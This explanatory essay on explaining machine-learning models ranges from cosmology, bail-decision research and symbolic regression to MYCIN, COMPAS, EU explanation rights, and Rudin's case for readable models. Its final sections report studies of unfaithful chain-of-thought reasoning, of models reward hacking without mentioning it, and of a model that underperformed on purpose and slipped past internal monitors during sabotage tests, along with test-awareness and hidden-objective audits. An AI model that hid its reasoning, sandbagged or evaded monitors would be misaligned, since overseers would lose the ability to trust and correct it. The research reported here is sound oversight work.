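A cosmology study shows how a network can improve overall while becoming worse at the measurement that matters. Neutrinos are very light particles, and cosmologists hope to estimate their mass from how matter clumps together across the universe. They train networks on simulated universes whose properties they have chosen. Simulations that go beyond the standard model of cosmology often need far more computation, so Krishnaraj, Bayer and colleagues (2025) tried to use fewer of them in *Transfer Learning Beyond the Standard Model*.

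A network was first trained on 22,000 standard simulations, in which neutrinos had no mass, and then fine-tuned on at most 1,400 in which they did. Its only input from each simulation was 79 numbers describing how strongly matter clumps at different scales. When these numbers were calculated in the usual way, the first round of training let the network reach the same overall accuracy with almost ten times fewer of the computationally demanding simulations that included neutrino mass.

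With a version of these numbers that is more sensitive to neutrinos, the overall error still fell, but the errors rose for neutrino mass and for σ₈, which measures how clumpy matter is. Neutrinos with mass smooth out small clumps, so a universe with few small clumps may have heavier neutrinos or a lower σ₈. This ambiguity comes from the physics, not the network. In the first round of training, a low σ₈ was the only possible explanation, so the network learned to infer it from a lack of small clumps and then had to unlearn this.

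Krishnaraj and colleagues checked this account using SHAP, an attribution method based on Shapley values. Before fine-tuning, more small-scale clumping raised the network's estimate of σ₈. After fine-tuning on 50 simulations, it lowered that estimate, and the estimate of neutrino mass now showed the pattern that σ₈ had shown before. The SHAP scores fit their explanation well but do not prove it.

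The study found larger average errors in this case rather than one definite false result, so Clubic's *L'IA donne les bonnes réponses, mais personne ne sait vraiment pourquoi* (2026) overstated the finding when it reported that the method gives a wrong answer. Still, a cosmologist who compared only the overall errors would have chosen the network that was worse at measuring neutrinos. Krishnaraj and colleagues could see the problem because they knew the right answer for every simulation. Nobody knows the right answer for the real universe, so the calibration has to check each quantity separately and include simulated universes that differ from the standard one.

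### Proposing a hypothesis

Scientists can get a hypothesis from anywhere, including an opaque network, because testing it does not depend on where it came from. The network only has to find a pattern that holds on held-out data, and someone then has to turn that pattern into a testable statement.

Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan did this in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024). They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether to jail people who are awaiting trial. The procedure went roughly as follows:

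1. They trained a network to predict the judges' decisions from defendants' mugshots. The mugshot alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions.
2. They used a second network to create realistic artificial faces, then altered each face gradually to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail.
3. They showed people pairs of these faces and asked them to describe the difference. People noticed that the faces with a lower predicted chance of jail looked better groomed.
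4. They looked for a pattern that grooming did not account for, and people noticed that faces with a lower predicted chance of jail also looked heavier.
5. They had other people rate real mugshots for both features and compared the ratings with what the judges had decided.

Defendants who looked well groomed or had heavier faces were jailed less often. Race, other demographic facts and features already known to psychologists did not explain these differences.

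Attribution scores alone would not have been enough here, because a map highlighting the hair and cheeks would not have shown whether tidiness, colour or shape mattered. Altering the faces produced examples that people could describe, and ratings of real mugshots then tested the idea without using the network.

The network's accuracy shows that mugshots contain information about judges' decisions, and the ratings show that grooming is part of that information. Neither result shows that judges respond to grooming. A defendant who looks tidy may have a steady job or have been sober when arrested, and the judge may be responding to that. An experiment could test this directly by changing a defendant's grooming and keeping everything else about the case the same.

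### From a network to a formula

In physics, a hypothesis often takes the form of an equation. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, traces the method back to BACON, a series of programs by Patrick Langley, Herbert Simon and others that looked for combinations of measurements that stay constant. For example, Jupiter is 5.20 times as far from the sun as the Earth is and takes 11.86 times as long to orbit it. The cube of the first number and the square of the second are both about 141. The cube and the square also match for the other planets, which is one of Kepler's laws.

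Modern programs try many formulas, alter and combine the best ones, and accept a longer formula only if it fits clearly better. They work best with few variables, so researchers sometimes train a network first, then search for a formula that describes one part of it. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2023), Pablo Lemos and colleagues applied this method to 30 years of data on the movements of the sun, planets and large moons. Beisbart counts this well-known study among the successes of AI in science.

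In one study, a neural network used a single learned function to calculate the force between every pair of bodies. It also had to learn each body's mass. The researchers built in two of Newton's laws of motion: the forces that two bodies exert on each other are equal and opposite, and a body's acceleration is the total force on it divided by its mass. They trained the network to match the observed accelerations, then ran symbolic regression on the learned function, which returned Newton's law of gravity. The network had also learned accurate masses.

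The same kind of search had produced five wrong laws from the orbit transformer. The most likely reason for the difference is that Lemos and colleagues' network had to calculate forces to make any prediction, while the transformer could predict positions in other ways.

The network found the law of gravity only after people had supplied the laws of motion and the assumption that bodies act on each other in pairs. This is still impressive, because Newton also used his laws of motion to work out the force of gravity. But if the built-in assumptions had been false, the search would still have returned some formula, and it might have fitted the data quite well.

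Lemos and colleagues could recognise the right formula because they already knew the law. If the law were unknown, the formula would be a hypothesis, and researchers would have to test it on something outside the data that produced it. Newton's law passed such a test in 1846, when astronomers used it to calculate where an unseen planet must be and found Neptune close to that position. A formula is much easier to test in this way than a network, because people can work out what it implies for cases that nobody has observed.

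### Confirming a hypothesis

A network's accuracy confirms a hypothesis only if that accuracy would have been less likely had the hypothesis been false. Probability theory makes this precise:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if the hypothesis is true) / P(result if a rival is true)

The network that predicted sexual orientation from photographs shows why high accuracy may be weak evidence for a causal explanation. A network should be able to predict orientation from faces if hormones before birth influenced both, but also if gay and straight people merely tend to groom themselves and pose differently on dating websites. If the accuracy is equally likely under both hypotheses, it doesn't change the odds between them, whether the AUC is 0.91 or 0.99.

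Researchers need evidence from a case where the hypotheses lead to different predictions. They could photograph everybody with the same grooming, pose and lighting, which should greatly reduce the network's accuracy if it depends only on differences in these. If the accuracy stayed high, they would still need evidence about hormones, since something else might affect the face.

King describes Adam, a robot that studied yeast in the 2000s. Adam started with existing biological knowledge and several competing hypotheses. It chose its own experiments to help decide between the hypotheses, ran them with laboratory equipment, and revised the probability of each hypothesis. King contrasts Adam with AlphaFold, for which people chose the problem, the data and the measure of success.

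Adam's hypotheses were written in logic, so people could read them. This made it possible to work out which experiments would distinguish between them. An opaque network might have suggested the same hypotheses, and the yeast experiments would have supported them just as strongly, but somebody would first have had to state them clearly enough to design the experiments.

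## When an explanation is demanded, and how the demand has changed since the 1980s

Unlike a biologist, people who must act on a network's output, or who are affected by how others use it, usually can't wait for someone to turn the network's pattern into a hypothesis and test it. Their reasons for wanting an explanation have changed as these systems moved from laboratories into hospitals and banks, and then began to carry out tasks on their own.

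### Programs that could answer "why?"

Cognitive scientists in the 1980s wanted explanations because, as McCloskey argued, a theory has to state which features of a system produce its behaviour. Engineers had a more practical reason, since they were building expert systems, programs that advise people in a specialised field. Michie, in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, defined such a program as a source of "advice and explanation".

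MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford developed in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, had several hundred hand-written rules. A doctor could ask why it had requested a piece of information and see the rule it was trying to apply, or ask how it had reached a conclusion and see the rules it had used. These explanations were faithful because the program ran on those rules. In a 1981 survey by Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe, doctors rated the ability to explain advice as the most important feature of such a program and did not insist on perfect accuracy.

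But an answer that accurately reported the program's rules could still leave out the reasons for them, which a doctor most needed. One MYCIN rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. In 1983 William Clancey pointed out that the rule didn't include the reason: the drug can permanently discolour growing teeth. A doctor who knew only the rule could see what the program had done, but not when it would be sensible to break the rule, for instance to save a child's life.

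Writing the rules was also slow. Gallant (1987), in *Automated Generation of Connectionist Expert Systems For Problems Involving Noise and Redundancy*, called this the hardest and most expensive part of making an expert system, and had a network learn from examples instead. His program, MACIE, could still answer "why?". Each input to a unit was 1 for true, −1 for false or 0 for unknown, and the unit's conclusion was true if the weighted sum was positive. The program justified a conclusion as follows:

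1. List the known inputs that pushed the sum in the direction it went.
2. Sort them by the size of their weights, largest first.
3. Take inputs from the top of the list until their weights add up to more than all the other weights combined.

Suppose four symptoms have weights of 6, 4, 3 and 2, and a patient has the first two. The first weight is less than the sum of the other three, but the first two add up to 10, which is more than the remaining 5. MACIE could therefore report that the first two symptoms are enough for the diagnosis, whatever the other two turn out to be. This is true of the unit, and a doctor could understand it because the inputs had names, unlike the hidden units of most later networks.

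### Classifiers that decide about people

A doctor could ignore MYCIN, which never went into routine use. By the 2010s, organisations were using trained classifiers to make decisions that the people affected could not ignore. In 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had an excellent prison record but a high score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts reoffending. Rodríguez discovered that somebody had answered one of the program's questions about him incorrectly. He could not show how much the mistake had raised his score, because the company behind COMPAS kept the formula secret.

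The COMPAS case shows why someone might want an explanation from a model that predicts well, although COMPAS is not a neural network. The prisoner's complaint concerned one input in his own case, so the model's accuracy across thousands of prisoners was irrelevant to it. To contest the decision, he needed to know how that input had affected his score.

Soldiers and analysts instead needed to know when to rely on a system. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, announced an explainable AI programme in 2016 and ran it until 2021. It wanted models that people could understand and trust to the right degree, without losing much accuracy. In their retrospective, David Gunning and colleagues (2021) reported that users preferred systems that explained their decisions. They also found that explanations improved people's performance only if the task was hard enough for them to need help,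 and that explanations were more useful when the system was wrong.

Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that people who asked for "interpretability" often wanted different things. Some wanted grounds for trust, some wanted to find causes, and others wanted a model that would work under new conditions or treat people fairly. He also separated three properties that people had in mind when they called a model transparent:

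- A person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time.
- Each part of the model, such as an input or a weight, has a meaning of its own.
- Researchers understand how the training procedure behaves, for example whether it will settle on a single answer.

A weighted sum of 5,000 inputs may have the second and third properties, but nobody could work through it by hand. Lipton therefore denied that simple kinds of model are always more interpretable than neural networks.

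*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that people need an explanation when they can't fully state what they want from a system, and so can't test for it. The hospitals in the pneumonia project wanted to send patients home safely, but they could only score how well a model predicted deaths among patients they had treated. According to Doshi-Velez and Kim, an explanation is unnecessary if mistakes have no serious consequences, or if people have studied the problem and used the system for long enough to trust it. They give aircraft collision avoidance systems as an example of systems that have earned this trust.

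They also wanted researchers to test explanations instead of relying on their own sense of what looked clear. The best test is whether an explanation helps its intended users do their real task. An easier test gives ordinary volunteers a simplified task. The easiest measures some property of the explanation, such as the number of rules, without involving people, but it is useful only if someone has already shown that the property helps people.

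### The right to an explanation in Europe

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists three other provisions that entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. A right to an explanation of the decision itself appears only in recital 71, part of the law's introductory text. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) describes scholars' disagreement over whether the GDPR therefore created a full right to an explanation or only a limited right to be informed.

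Two judgments by the EU's highest court have since made the right more useful. The first, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the court held that a credit score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An agency that only supplies scores can therefore no longer avoid the rules by arguing that the lender makes the final decision.

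The second case began when an Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, states that the customer must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result could be appropriate. If the company claims the information is a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

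Even if a company uses an opaque network, it can run the network again with, say, a higher income to tell a customer how different data would have changed the result. The answer will be correct about the network but won't show that a higher income would make her more likely to pay. She doesn't need that to challenge the decision. If changing only her postcode changes the result, she has something specific to object to.

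Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The official text, on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from certain high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness or screen job applications. Anyone whom such a decision seriously affects in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Recital 171, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 171*, adds that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights. Article 86 goes further than the GDPR because it also applies when a human made the decision.

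The organisation that uses the system has to give the explanation, even if someone else built it. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) points to another duty that should help. Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for their users to interpret the output. The paper proposes standard cards that describe what an explanation method does, which an organisation could also use when it answers an affected person.

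The new right will probably have little practical effect before December 2027. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act to postpone Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list. Article 86, which creates the right, is in Chapter IX, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk are in one of the postponed sections.

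Even then, many systems may be exempt, because the amended Act covers a high-risk system already on the market before that date only if its design later changes significantly. Laura Caroli, one of the Act's negotiators, warned before the amendment passed that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the Act indefinitely (Soares, 2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*). Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

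AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, says companies may also avoid the requirements by arguing that a system on the list qualifies for an exception and is not high-risk. The amending regulation still requires a provider that claims this exception to document its reasons, which national authorities can ask to see. For now, someone who wants an explanation of a credit decision has a better chance of getting one under the GDPR.

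### London's argument from medicine

The philosopher Alex John London argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that doctors should not insist on explanations at the expense of accuracy. Doctors prescribed aspirin because it worked for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they prescribe lithium for bipolar disorder because it works, though they still don't fully understand why it steadies patients' moods. London thinks knowledge of mechanisms in medicine is often incomplete or mistaken, so careful testing is a better guide than a plausible explanation.

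Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack predict death, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress them. This reasoning was plausible but mistaken. In a randomised trial of two of these drugs, 56 of the 730 patients taking them had died after about ten months, compared with 22 of the 725 on a placebo.

The same trial shows the limits of London's comparison. Irregular heartbeats did predict death, so a test of predictive accuracy would not have revealed the drugs' danger. Doctors discovered it by testing what happened when they prescribed the drugs. Medicine can do without mechanisms because it has trials of this kind, whereas a network usually has only a held-out score. London recognised part of this problem and wanted each system restricted to the use it had been validated for. By that standard, accurate predictions of deaths in hospital would not have justified using the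 pneumonia networks to send patients home.

Some networks have now passed the right kind of test, a randomized trial. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which a network helped decide how many radiologists were needed and marked suspicious areas. Screening with the network found cancer in 6.4 women per 1,000, compared with 5.0 under the usual method, and reduced the number of readings by 44%. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. Later results showed that cancers appearing between screenings were no more common with the network, so the reduction in readings did not seem to cause more dangerous cancers to be missed.

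Running this trial did not require a description of the network's internal calculations. The result is good evidence for using that network in similar screening programmes. It is weaker evidence for using it with different scanners. It is also weaker evidence about new versions of the software, because a company can retrain a network, whereas a drug's molecule stays the same.

London's argument is about whether to adopt a system, and it works best where trials are possible and the aim is to help patients as a group. It doesn't help much with Rodríguez's complaint. Even if a trial showed that parole boards make better decisions on average with COMPAS, he would still have had no way to find out how much the wrong answer had harmed his case.

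### Rudin's alternative

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that people need not choose between accuracy and explanation. DARPA had illustrated its explainable AI programme with a chart showing the most accurate kinds of model as the hardest to explain. Rudin pointed out that the chart was not based on real data. In her experience, simple models often do as well as complicated ones when the inputs are meaningful facts about a case and researchers have prepared the data carefully.

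Reoffending was one of her main examples. She described a one-sentence model that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. On data from a Florida county, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) got a similar result with a model that used only age and the number of previous convictions. It was right about 67% of the time, compared with about 65% for COMPAS. With a model like this, Rodríguez could have worked out the effect of a wrong entry himself.

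Rudin also objected to explaining an opaque model with a second, simpler one, as some versions of LIME and other surrogate methods do. If the simple model always agreed with the original, people could use it instead. If it sometimes disagreed, the explanation would be wrong in those cases, and the person affected would not know which ones.

Rudin also had a theoretical reason for optimism. Breiman had shown that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and Rudin argued that a large enough group of good models is likely to include a readable one. This is plausible, but for a particular problem such a model may not exist, or may take too long to find. She proposed that for some high-stakes decisions, nobody should use an opaque model if a readable one performs equally well. London could accept this rule without giving up his argument. He and Rudin disagree about what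 to do when the opaque model is more accurate, and how often that happens is an empirical question.

### How a readable model works

Generalized additive models with interactions, the kind that Caruana and colleagues used on the pneumonia data in 2015, are among the most accurate readable models. They calculate the probability p of an outcome such as death from a sum:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

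Here β is a starting value. Each fᵢ is a curve that depends on one feature, such as age, and each fᵢⱼ is a surface that depends on two, such as age and cancer. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no surfaces.

The training program makes a small adjustment to one feature's curve at a time to reduce the remaining error, and cycles through the features thousands of times. It then checks which pairs of features would reduce the error further and adds only the best few. A person can plot every feature's curve, and each pair's surface as a coloured map.

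Suppose the starting value is −3. A patient's age adds 1.2, low blood pressure adds 0.6, the combination of age and cancer adds 0.4, and asthma subtracts 0.5. The total is −1.3, which is a risk of 21%. A doctor who thinks the asthma value reflects intensive care can set it to zero, which raises the total to −0.8 and the risk to 31%. The doctor can see exactly what this changes, though the new figure is a judgement and not an estimate from data.

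Caruana and colleagues compared these models with others on the pneumonia data and on a much larger dataset, which they used to predict whether patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. These were the AUCs:

| Model | Death from pneumonia | Return to hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| A curve for each feature | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Curves and pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |
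| Random forest | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

The last two models combine so many decision trees that nobody can read them. The model built from curves and pairs beat both of them on pneumonia, and on returns to hospital it was only 0.001 behind the boosted trees. This supports Rudin's view for data of this kind. But the second dataset had nearly 4,000 features, so although each curve was readable, which gave the model Lipton's second property, no doctor could have kept the whole model in mind.

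Readable models lose more accuracy when single inputs have no meaning of their own. The brightness of one pixel is almost no help in telling whether a photograph shows a cat, because the cat may be anywhere in the picture, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. On the letter task, Frosst and Hinton's tree was about 15 percentage points less accurate than the networks it was based on. An additive model can't represent a risk that depends on three features together unless someone adds a term for it.

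Chaofan Chen, Rudin and colleagues (2019) tried to make image classification easier to interpret without losing much accuracy. Their network identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs. It was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of similar design. But most of the calculation still takes place in hidden layers, which determine what counts as similar. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed that the network could treat two image patches as alike when people saw no resemblance. Such a network is easier to examine than an ordinary image network, but much harder to read than a set of curves.

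A readable model doesn't guarantee good decisions either. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) had 3,800 people estimate the prices of flats with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's calculation were better at predicting its output. But they were worse at noticing its large mistakes on unusual flats, apparently because they had too much information.

### Reasons that a model writes itself

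Language models seem to make explanations easier to get, because a user can ask for one. Many also write out steps of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Asking a model for its reasons resembles asking MYCIN "why?", but MYCIN displayed the rules it had actually used. A language model generates its reasons the same way as any other text, so they may not match the calculation that produced the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, described carrying the one after adding two numbers by a different method.

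In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 accurately explain their answers. In one experiment, they showed the models worked multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "A". The models then chose "A" more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote arguments for it. Across 13 tasks, biases of this kind reduced accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

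Those models are old, and later ones learned to write long chains of reasoning through training that rewarded correct answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, like this:

1. They asked a multiple-choice question and recorded the answer.
2. They asked it again with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option, or a file that seemed to contain the answer key.
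3. They kept the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. They counted how often the written reasoning acknowledged the hint, and corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. The reasoning that left it out was longer on average, so length was not a sign of completeness. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model in six settings where it could earn a high score by exploiting a flaw. It learned to exploit the flaw more than 99% of the time, but in five of the settings its reasoning mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

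The experiment is strong because the researchers placed the hint themselves, so they knew what had changed the answer. But a model can copy a hinted answer without reasoning. Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argued that written reasoning is more revealing when a model can't do the task without it. They found that models struggled to hide what they were doing on such tasks unless people gave them a lot of help.

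In a 2025 study by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model that read an AI system's reasoning caught 95% of the system's attempts to cheat on programming tasks, while one that saw only the system's actions caught 60%. Written reasoning can therefore be useful evidence of misconduct even if it often leaves out what influenced an answer. But when the researchers trained the system not to write about cheating, it kept cheating and no longer mentioned it in its reasoning.

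### Monitoring systems that act

The researchers in Baker's study wanted to catch harmful behaviour by a system that was writing and running code, not to contest a decision. Such a system may take many steps with no person checking each one. Catching harmful behaviour has become a major reason to want an explanation in the 2020s, and the people asking are often the developers. Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers coauthored a 2025 paper that called written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents.

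OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that this kind of monitoring has become less reliable. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without detection, and it sometimes got past the company's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in innocent-looking text.

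OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it instructed the model to evade its monitors. It also considers Astra better behaved. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. If the flags depended partly on written reasoning, some of that difference could come from Astra's reasoning revealing less. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because actions leave evidence too, but the lower count is weaker evidence of better behaviour than it would be if Astra were as easy to monitor as Sol.

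Astra's design has also caused worry because, according to Fortune (2026), it uses a looped transformer, a network that can pass its activity through the same layers repeatedly and so do more of its work without producing text. The safety researchers who spoke to Fortune were less alarmed by Astra itself than by the prospect that other companies would extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps at all.

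OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. One candidate is examining the model's internal activity, which Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model with the hidden aim of exploiting known errors in the system that scored its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that succeeded could examine the model's internal activity, for example with sparse autoencoders, and search its training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages, and it failed. The result shows that access to more than a model's answers is valuable, but because the successful teams could also search the training data, it doesn't show how much of their success came from internal methods.

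Anthropic used such methods in its safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested, so it may have behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The pneumonia networks had also passed tests that differed from real use, but they could not detect the difference and adjust their behaviour. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal features connected with recognising a test, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests.
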